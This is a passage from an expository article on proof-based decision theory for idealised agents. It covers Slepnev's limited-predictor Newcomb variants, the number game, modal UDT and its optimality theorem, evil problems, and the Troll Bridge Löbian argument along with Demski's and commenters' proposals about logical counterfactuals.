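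In the first version, the agent searches all proofs in ZFC up to a length N, and the predictor searches all proofs in PA, however long. The agent's search is finite, so every step of it can be checked in PA, and PA proves what the agent does. ZFC has a short proof that PA does this and that its conclusion is correct. The agent therefore proves that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes, and hence that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent takes one box, the predictor finds a proof that it does, and the box is full.

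The second version swaps the two searches, so the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to the limit N and the agent can search all PA proofs. By retracing the predictor's search, the agent can prove in PA what the box contains, so it takes both boxes whether the box is full or empty. Since ZFC proves that PA is sound, this argument gives a short ZFC proof that the agent will two-box. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

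So the agent does well when it can prove that the predictor is right but can't work out what the prediction will be. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two results using oracles instead of the length limit.

A comment under the first post suggests that the agent in the second version may be right to take both boxes, because PA cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing but does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. One might have expected PA to prove both statements, one of them spuriously, or neither.

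### The number game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, also due to Slepnev, in which a human profits from the agent's power to predict her. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works, but she has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9. The agent can simulate her completely, so T proves that her number is 9, that writing 1 yields 1, and that writing any other number yields 0. The agent writes 1, and the human leaves with nine of the ten dollars.

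Soares and Fallenstein find this uncomfortable, because the player with less predictive power gets the better outcome. They compare her advantage to a first mover's, although neither player moves first.

Against a machine that always prints 9, writing 1 would be correct. The human writes 9 only because she expects the agent to give way, and she might well write 5 against a player known to insist on 5. But the agent's theorems are the same for the human as for the machine. By working through her reasoning, T proves unconditionally that her number is 9, and the best reply to 9 is the same whatever her reason for choosing it.

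### Formulas in place of programs

Arguments about what T can and cannot prove are easy to get wrong, but provability logic makes many of them mechanical. Logicians have studied it since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Its formulas combine □ with letters for statements and ordinary connectives such as "and" and "not". Its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem, □(□S → S) → □S.

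In modal UDT, the formula Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ means that the j-th best outcome occurs. Exactly one Aᵢ and exactly one Uⱼ are true. The world's formulas may contain the Aᵢ anywhere, since the world can run the agent. The agent can prove things about the world but cannot run it, so its formulas may contain the Uⱼ only inside a □.

The agent then follows the best-first search of Soares and Fallenstein, now checking at each step whether □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true. If every check fails, it takes action 1.

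These definitions look circular, because the A's refer to the U's and the U's refer to the A's. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that they nevertheless have a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. A computer can find the solution by working through stages:

- At stage 0, every statement that begins with □ counts as true.
- At any later stage, □S counts as true if S was true at all earlier stages.

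The agent's action at one stage thus depends only on earlier stages, so the calculation is not circular. Each statement's value stops changing after finitely many stages, and this final value is its actual truth value. T proves a statement if the statement is true at every stage. Stage 0 corresponds to an inconsistent T, which proves everything.

Suppose the agent must choose between five and ten dollars. Let A₁ be taking the five and A₂ taking the ten. U₁, the better outcome, is true exactly when A₂ is, and U₂ is true exactly when A₁ is. The agent first checks □(A₁ → U₁), which is equivalent to □¬A₁ because U₁ requires the other action. If that check fails, the agent checks □(A₂ → U₁), which always succeeds. So A₁ is true exactly when □¬A₁ is.

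| Stage | □¬A₁ | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | the five |
| 1 | false | the ten |
| 2 and later | false | the ten |

At stage 0 every check succeeds, so the agent takes the first action it asks about. This makes ¬A₁ false at stage 0, so □¬A₁ is false at stage 1 and every later stage, and the agent takes the ten at those stages. T doesn't prove that the agent takes the ten, because that statement is false at stage 0.

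### When modal UDT cannot be beaten

The setting is restricted enough that one can prove a general result about how well the agent does on *provably extensional* problems. A problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. This condition expresses the idea that in a fair problem, the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. The condition holds whenever the agent never appears inside a □ in the world's formulas.

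The optimality theorem states that for every provably extensional problem there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

The proof uses a φ that lists the one outcome an extensional problem assigns to each action. PA+φ then proves what each action leads to, so the search stops no later than the best available outcome. The search cannot stop at a better outcome, because the agent would then take the action proved to lead there and, since PA+φ is sound, would get an outcome that no agent can get.

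In a stronger version of the theorem, the extra axioms can always be statements of consistency. This removes most of the worry that the theorem is empty because it lets φ contain the answers. PA+1 adds the consistency of PA, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, every system past some point in this series is strong enough.

For every problem there is a suitable statement φ, but no single φ works for all problems, as an "evil" problem shows. The LessWrong user drnickbone had described such problems informally, and they translate directly into provability logic. One example is built around modal UDT with plain PA and two actions. The world computes what this agent would do in the problem and compares the result with the actual player's action. The player gets the best outcome if the two actions differ and the second best if they match.

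Modal UDT always matches itself, so it always gets the second-best outcome. At stage 0 it takes action 1, because every check succeeds. At stage 1 it has not yet taken action 2, so "A₂ → U₁" has been true so far, and it takes action 2. From stage 2 on, no check for the best outcome succeeds, but the first check for the second-best outcome always does, so the agent takes action 1. A program that always takes action 2 therefore gets the best outcome.

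This evil problem is provably extensional, since it compares the player's action with a fixed standard, but the assumption about axioms fails. "Modal UDT takes action 1" is true, but PA doesn't prove it, because it is false at stage 1. Adding it to PA produces a new agent, which proves that action 2 yields the best outcome and takes it, although there is another evil problem for the new agent.

It is unclear how much this should count against the theory. A commenter argued that a rival unsurprisingly does better than modal UDT because it has to calculate for longer to work out which action wins. Modal UDT could do equally well if it were told what the rival had decided. A constant program calculates nothing, but whoever wrote it had to pick the right constant.

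Comparing the agent with a rival may also be the wrong test. Another test is whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. In its own evil problem it would not have, because the action the world compares with the agent's would have changed in the same way.

### Worlds that react to proofs

If the agent appears inside a □ in the definition of the world, what T can prove about the agent affects the payoff, and the optimality theorem no longer applies. A small change to the two bills gives an example. Suppose action 2 always yields the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 yields the worst outcome if T proves that the agent does not take action 1, and the best outcome otherwise.

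If T is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because T has no proof that it doesn't take it. The program that always takes action 1 does get it. Modal UDT does not:

| Stage | □¬A₁ | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 | worst |
| 1 | false | 2 | middle |
| 2 and later | false | 2 | middle |

At stage 1, the agent has not yet taken action 2, so "A₂ → U₁" has not yet failed, and the agent takes action 2. From stage 2 on, "A₂ → U₂" is the first check to succeed. The agent takes action 1 only at stage 0, where it gets the worst outcome, so "If the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome" is true at every stage, and T proves it.

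This failure is harder to excuse than the one on the evil problem. T proves exactly one outcome for each action, so nothing warns the agent that its information is poor. The agent's choice looks correct by its own theorems, which imply that action 1 would have given the worst outcome. But the theorem about action 1 describes only cases in which T has apparently refuted that action. In those cases the search order, like the chicken rule, makes the agent take an action it would otherwise reject. The search order, which protects the agent from spurious proofs, therefore determines what it believes about action 1.

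An agent can solve a given evil problem with extra axioms, but they cannot help it with the following pair of worlds. In the first, the outcome is good if T proves that the agent takes action 1, and bad otherwise. The second is the same, except that T must prove that the agent takes action 2. A program that always takes action 1 gets the good outcome in the first world, and one that always takes action 2 gets it in the second. No modal agent gets the good outcome in both, even though it knows which world it is in.

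A modal agent refers to the world only inside a □, and at stage 0 every □ statement is true whatever the world is like. The agent therefore takes the same action in both worlds at stage 0. That action is wrong in one of them, so in that world "the agent takes the right action" is not true at every stage. T therefore does not prove it, and the outcome is bad. A search for proofs in PA+φ is also expressed by a statement that begins with □, so the same argument covers agents with additional axioms.

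*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers giving the stronger axioms to the predictor as well. Its "escalating" agent uses PA+1, PA+2 and so on in successive proof searches, so that later searches can rely on the consistency of the systems used in earlier ones. Even a predictor that reasons in PA+100 cannot always predict what such an agent does, and in worlds with this predictor, a constant program can again do better than the agent.

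### Whether such problems are fair

"Agent simulates predictor" is unfair under the extensional definition, because two programs that take the same action can receive different payoffs. The program "return 1" gets $1,000,000, but a program that returns 1 after a calculation too long for S to follow in N symbols gets nothing. Slepnev had excluded worlds of this kind when he introduced the proof-based agent in 2010. A defender of the agent could say that the problem penalizes a way of thinking and therefore cannot show that the agent chose badly.

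One commenter compared Slepnev's problem with a world that rewards agents for picking options in alphabetical order. An agent that maximises utility can win there only if it can suspend its maximising. The commenter thought Slepnev's problem more reasonable, though it too depends on the agent's computation. The predictor in Slepnev's problem does try to find out which action the agent will take, though its method has limits.

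Real predictors have limits too. Soares and Fallenstein stress that Newcomb-like problems don't require perfect prediction, and describe an agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Such predictors are likely to find some programs easier to predict than others, even when the programs act alike. A theory judged only on provably extensional problems therefore leaves out much of what made Newcomb's problem interesting.

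Two-boxers have a different reason to be unimpressed. The agent in Slepnev's problem has proved that the opaque box is empty, so it is in much the same position as someone looking into a transparent box. Schwarz holds that it is rational to take both boxes when they are transparent, and on this view the agent did the right thing. This reply is consistent, but anyone who defended the agent's one-boxing by pointing to its winnings cannot use it.

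### Deciding before the proof turns up

The agent would do better if it ignored what it had proved about the box, because finding the long proof does harm only if the agent uses it. A commenter asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N brings only $1,000. The reply was that the agent can prove this but can't respond to it, because it is programmed to choose the action with the best proven utility, and proving a theorem doesn't change its code.

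An agent can, however, take its own running time into account. In the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished by then. An agent with a proof oracle finishes quickly because the oracle answers at once. Without an oracle, the agent can use the search whose length limit depends on the proofs it has found, and keep track of how long that search takes. If the proof it needs has length L, the number of steps in the search grows doubly exponentially with L. The agent one-boxes if N is larger than that number.

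That condition is hard to meet. Any proof about the world has to quote the world program, which has to contain N. If N is a large number with no pattern, writing it down takes about log N symbols. The proof is at least that long, so finding it by trying all strings takes more than N steps, which is too late. The agent succeeds only if N has a very compact definition, such as a tower of exponents.

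A more general proposal is to fix the choice early, on the basis of a small amount of computation, and to let later results affect only how the agent carries it out. This treats a mathematical discovery in the way that updateless agents treat an observation. In Slepnev's problem the agent has to stop at a point that meets two conditions:

- It is early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does if it decides now.
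- It is late enough for the agent to have proved that the predictor makes no mistakes within its limit, so that it can never collect from two full boxes.

The commenter who stated these conditions thought it very unlikely that any proof length meets both, because of the length-limited version of Löb's theorem. An agent has better prospects if it uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. This agent can learn to trust the predictor from the predictor's record in similar cases, well before the agent could prove anything about the predictor's reliability.

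But the agent then needs a record of the predictor's accuracy. In the same discussion, another participant asked how the agent could know the predictor would be right the first time. An agent with much more computing power could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor's accuracy depends partly on the agent. Someone also has to choose the stopping point, which raises the same problem as the mathematical coin in counterfactual mugging.

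Another proposal keeps the long search but replaces proved utilities with expected utilities, calculated from probabilities for logical statements. If the agent thinks that the predictor's axioms are probably consistent, it may expect more money from one-boxing, but the proposal's author could not prove that it does. The agent might instead treat two-boxing as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent, in which case the predictor could "prove" that the agent one-boxes and fill the box anyway. Two-boxing would then look profitable because of a conditional about an action the agent doesn't take, as with the spurious proofs.

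Choosing early is also awkward when the agent's output has several parts. Suppose it must name the boxes it wants and also report the result of a long calculation. It should name the boxes early enough for the predictor to follow, but it can't finish the calculation that early. The agent would have to work out how to divide its output and how much computation to use on each part, all within the predictor's limit.

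## The troll bridge, where the agent proves that a safe crossing would fail

A predictor too weak to follow the agent can cost it money. In *Troll Bridge*, the agent loses 10 without any predictor, because of doubts about its own logic. The agent can cross a river by a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay off the bridge and wade through the stream, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, worth −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The formal version makes this precise. The troll acts if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

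```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA proves a contradiction else 10
    return 0
```

The agent uses PA as its formal system T and follows this rule:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "A()=cross → U()=10":
        return "cross"
    elif PA proves "A()=stay → U()=10":
        return "stay"
    elif PA proves "A()=cross → U()=0":
        return "cross"
    elif PA proves "A()=stay → U()=0":
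        return "stay"
    else:
        return "stay"
```

This is a best-first search that omits the worst outcome. Demski credits the results about it to Sam Eisenstat.

### The proof

Let S be the statement "A()=cross → U()=−10". The following argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose that S has a proof in PA.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
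4. Either theorem conflicts with S, so PA proves "A()≠cross".
5. By explosion, PA then proves "A()=cross → U()=10". PA can check that this proof exists and that the agent's first test therefore succeeds. So PA also proves "A()=cross".
6. PA has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() returns −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is S. This used only the supposition in line 1, so PA proves "□S → S".
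8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

Demski's version omits line 5, which a reader supplied. Another reader noticed that Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, a step that is not valid in general. If it were, one could assume "□B → B" for any statement B, derive B, and so prove "(□B → B) → B", which PA does not prove for every B. The proof above avoids this problem because it starts by assuming that S has a proof, and no assumptions remain when it applies Löb's theorem.

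PA also proves "A()=stay → U()=0" from the code of U(). If PA is sound, the agent's first three tests fail and the fourth succeeds, so the agent stays and gets 0. But soundness implies consistency, so the bridge would have held, and a program whose only line is "return cross" gets 10.

The troll checks PA and never looks at how the agent decides, so the problem is provably extensional, and the optimality theorem for modal UDT applies. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 can prove that crossing yields 10, and it crosses. But a troll that looks for contradictions in PA+1 stops that agent by the same eight steps. (Demski's post does not discuss these two cases.)

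### Why the chicken rule does not help

The proof of S is spurious by the definition used for the two bills, since S is true only because the agent stays. The agent's best-first search gives it the same protection against such proofs that the chicken rule gives.

With the two bills, this protection works because a false theorem about the ten would conflict with a true one. On the bridge, no true theorem conflicts with S, because to prove "A()=cross → U()=10", PA would have to rule out its own inconsistency in the case where the agent crosses, and it cannot. S therefore refutes nothing, so the chicken rule never applies.

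The rule even contributes to the proof. In line 5, PA becomes inconsistent because the agent does what PA has proved it won't do. Demski calls the result a catch-22, since the agent needs the chicken rule to avoid one kind of Löbian proof, but the rule makes another kind possible. He does not recommend dropping the rule, because the spurious proofs it prevents are much more common than trolls.

### A shorter example with the same conclusion

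Eisenstat's original example had no troll. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a simplified form of it as a counterexample to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. Roughly, the conjecture is that if "φ → ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ → not ψ", then ψ would have happened if φ had been true.

Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent returns 1 if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10", and otherwise returns 2. Suppose, inside PA, that the agent returns 1 and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, and the agent has found a proof that action 1 yields 10. PA can check this, so PA proves that the agent returns 1 and gets 10. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove that action 1 yields 0, so it does not refute the supposition. PA together with the supposition therefore proves its own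 consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent, so PA proves "A()=1 → U()=0".

PA does not prove the opposite, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

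The conjecture still fails if the agent searches only for proofs of length up to n. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is then about log n long. PA now also has a proof that action 1 yields 10, which traces the agent's run to show that it returns 2, but this proof is longer than n. If it were shorter, the agent would find it and return 1.

The *Counterexample* locates the mistake in the step from "the agent returns 1" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step goes backwards from effect to cause. The step is logically valid, but people don't ordinarily predict the consequences of an action this way. Pearl's method blocks such steps in causal diagrams, but nobody had an equally good method for logical dependence.

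### Whether crossing is evidence or control

Demski objects to the theorem the agent relies on. In his view, the agent should be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of an explosion. It also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He does not object to its decision to stay, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

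A commenter made the same reasoning sound sensible. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that it is consistent, which means that it is inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up. Anyone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that the bridge will blow up. Another commenter accepted this inference for an observer but not for the agent, because the consistency of the agent's logic affects what the agent does, not the other way round. An agent making a decision should therefore consider only what its crossing would cause.

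Some proponents of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. One commenter defended the agent by arguing that if someone reasoning in PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so its consistency depends on the ball. In the same way, the commenter argued, it depends on whether the agent does something its code rules out. Demski replied that PA proves that no statement is true together with its negation, so an agent using PA can be sure that the ball will not do both, even though it is unsure whether PA is consistent.

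Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that she should therefore not move the queen. When questioned, Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish can be good evidence of further mistakes. He still rejected the inference when the move looks foolish *only because* of the mistakes expected to follow it. He also admitted that the proof-based agent might not be reasoning this way, since it has an independent reason to stay, which is that it takes no risks and cannot know that crossing is safe.

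Troll Bridge parallels the smoking lesion problem, with inconsistency in place of the lesion, crossing in place of smoking, and the explosion in place of cancer. A proof-based agent ignores links that T cannot prove, but T can prove the link in Troll Bridge because it depends on the agent's own code. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" and takes it as evidence that proof-based decision theory is a form of EDT.

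A reader suspected that the argument depended on the last line of the agent's code and would fail if that line were "cross". Demski replied that one could change the troll so that it also blew up the bridge whenever the agent reached the last line. This change isn't necessary with the rule given above, because PA always proves that staying yields 0, so the agent never reaches the last line. The reader also proposed an agent that searches through a range of utilities from best to worst, but agreed after Demski's reply that the proof works for that agent too.

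### An agent that can weigh the risk

In August 2019, a LessWrong user named Sauer objected that an agent confident in its logic but not certain of it would cross. If p is the probability that PA is inconsistent, crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below one half.

Demski then added a version of the problem for agents with probabilities. The agent assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and follows this rule:

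- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line. Suppose "crossing yields −10" has a proof and the agent crosses. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever has a proof, so crossing cannot have had the higher expected utility. The agent must have crossed because of the first line, so the troll blows up the bridge. So "crossing yields −10" is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it does have a proof.

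The agent therefore stays no matter how unlikely it thinks the first line is to apply, and no matter how small the loss from an explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than about 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski's agent still stays, which is much harder to defend than the refusal of an agent that can act only on proofs. The one remaining defence is that this version is not extensional, because the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing.

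The agent does not learn to cross from experience either. Demski treats random exploration as a relative of the chicken rule, and his troll punishes exploratory crossings too. He considers an agent based on logical induction that faces the bridge repeatedly. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again. Demski states this result without proving it. A commenter doubted that Löb's theorem applies to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski pointed to Critch's version for proofs of limited length but granted that it needs further assumptions.

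An agent that learns by trial and error, without any logic, may never learn to cross if the troll punishes exploration. But if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses every time and never has reason to change its mind. Demski counts a case as a real Troll Bridge only if the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs and it still seems that the agent could have crossed safely. A troll that blows up everyone who lacks a record of safe crossings meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody can build up such a record.

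One commenter thought that an agent could avoid the harmful proof by reasoning that it is generally sensible, concluding that the bridge will hold, and thinking no further. Demski objected that the proof is short, while an agent's first beliefs are usually poor. The agent would have to stop after its beliefs became reliable but before it found the proof, and there may be no such point. The commenter also suggested letting the agent return to its earlier beliefs after a harmful discovery. But the agent has to change something to avoid making the discovery again, and that change may reveal what it was supposed to forget.

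### Counterfactuals that proofs do not determine

Eisenstat took the bridge as an argument for CDT in a broad sense, meaning any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals instead of by what follows from adding the action to one's beliefs. If the agent's counterfactual value for crossing can stay high when PA proves that crossing yields −10, the agent may cross anyway, so line 3 of the proof fails. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested a more cautious remedy, in which the agent keeps using proofs but accepts only those in which its action causes the utility.

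Demski long doubted such proposals because nobody could say what the correct logical counterfactuals were. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) compares this question to probability, where the laws constrain which combinations of beliefs are coherent but not which beliefs to start with. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise allow many counterfactuals and rule out only the incoherent ones.

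The most permissive theory he considers has a basic conditional C(A|B), read as "if B were the case, A would be". It has one main axiom:

if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.

So a counterfactual about an action has to be right if the agent takes that action. The agent takes the action that looks best, without a chicken rule or forced exploration. It can cross the bridge, but Demski rejects the theory because it permits an agent's counterfactual expectations to differ from its conditional ones. He argues that an agent whose expectations differ in this way would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

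The view at the other extreme, which EDT and proof-based decision theory share, is that considering an action is just like learning that one has taken it. This view rules out the Dutch book but leads to Troll Bridge, because "crossing yields −10" and "I cross" together imply a payoff of −10.

Demski proposes that the conditional and counterfactual expectations agree in every real situation but can differ in some hypothetical ones. For example, an agent might value crossing at 10 and staying at 0 under both. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, as line 1 of the proof supposes, the conditional expectation of crossing would drop to −10, but the counterfactual one need not. The agent could then still cross because crossing looks best, which is not a dumb reason, and the bridge would hold. "□S → S" is therefore no longer a theorem, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof that crossing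 yields −10, the conditional expectation stays at 10, and the two expectations always agree in practice.

A troll could punish agents whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that such a troll would punish everyone who departs from EDT, and since agents that follow EDT don't cross, nobody could cross safely.

The difficult part is explaining why the two expectations should agree if no rule makes them equal. Demski wants agents to learn this agreement, and illustrates the obstacle with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold 1 and 10. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. On a physical hypothesis, which treats the prediction as fixed, one box is worth 10 × ½ = 5 and both are worth 6. On a logical hypothesis, one box is worth 10 and both are worth 1. The logical hypothesis gives the right payoff for whichever action the agent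 takes. But an agent with the permissive theory that takes one box and receives 10 may conclude that it would have received 11 from both. It never observes what the other action would have paid, so nothing corrects this belief.

Ordinary conditional bets avoid this, because a bet about taking both boxes is refunded if the agent takes one. But ordinary conditional probabilities also have to agree with any proof of "B → A", which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski would like conditional bets that keep the refund without having to agree with such proofs. This means giving up the standard formula P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B), even when P(B) is not zero. He had not constructed such bets and expected they would probably still need a chicken rule.

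A commenter worried that an agent that could regard crossing as good despite a proof that it is bad might ignore proofs elsewhere too. Demski accepted this as unavoidable in any solution, because an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will refuse to cross. He added that his agent would never see such a proof, but that depends on the construction working, and readers later asked whether anyone had done the mathematics. One reader offered an alternative theory that he said crosses the bridge and cooperates with a copy of itself, but it did not explain how an agent would learn its counterfactuals. In January 2026, LessWrong users were still linking to Demski's proposal.

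### Is logic too brittle for this?

One reader of the 2021 post called Troll Bridge a paradox like Russell's rather than a genuine problem. The reader argued that all reasoning in PA is worthless if PA is inconsistent, and that if PA is consistent, one cannot assume both that the agent crosses and that it has a proof that crossing yields −10. According to the reader, the same method could show that crossing implies 1 = 2.

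Demski answered that a proof may suppose anything, even something that contradicts an earlier supposition. For example, the usual proof that A implies "not not A" supposes both A and its negation. The argument for 1 = 2 fails because PA cannot assume that whatever it proves is true, so it cannot infer that 1 = 2 from the existence of a proof of a contradiction in PA. It can infer that the bridge blows up, because the troll would then blow it up.

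A second critic accepted the proof but doubted that it teaches much about agents in the real world, where one can prove almost nothing of interest. Formal logic is brittle, because a single contradiction implies everything and a proof with a few small errors is not a proof. The critic imagined someone assuming that rockets follow perfect conic sections, such as ellipses, and deriving an impossibility by dividing by a quantity that is zero only for perfect curves. Real rockets always deviate from such curves, and even a small deviation would remove the impossibility. Troll Bridge might likewise depend on a perfection that no real agent has.

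Demski defended the proof-based agent as a simplified model whose lessons often carry over. The argument requires the agent to fully believe the proofs it finds, but the agent can also reason in other ways. He said its probabilities need not even be consistent, as long as the axioms describing them are. The critic could not see how such an agent would prove anything about its expected utility if its probabilities conflicted.

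The probabilistic version answers part of the criticism, since that agent has uncertain beliefs and still refuses to cross. But it gives probability 1 to everything it has proved, and relaxing this slightly can change the outcome. A logical inductor works like a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements. A proof normally moves a statement's price to 1, because some trader can bet without limit on what has been proved. In one variant with a cap on bets, the agent could keep doubting a proof that the bridge will explode. The step from "□S" to "S" then fails, and the agent crosses.

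This supports the critic's suspicion that the result depends on strict obedience to logic. Demski does not claim that an agent without this strictness is defective, but he finds it unsatisfying because making it respond fully to proofs would improve its beliefs and worsen its decisions. He sees no principled reason for the agent to be less exact about this bridge than about everything else.
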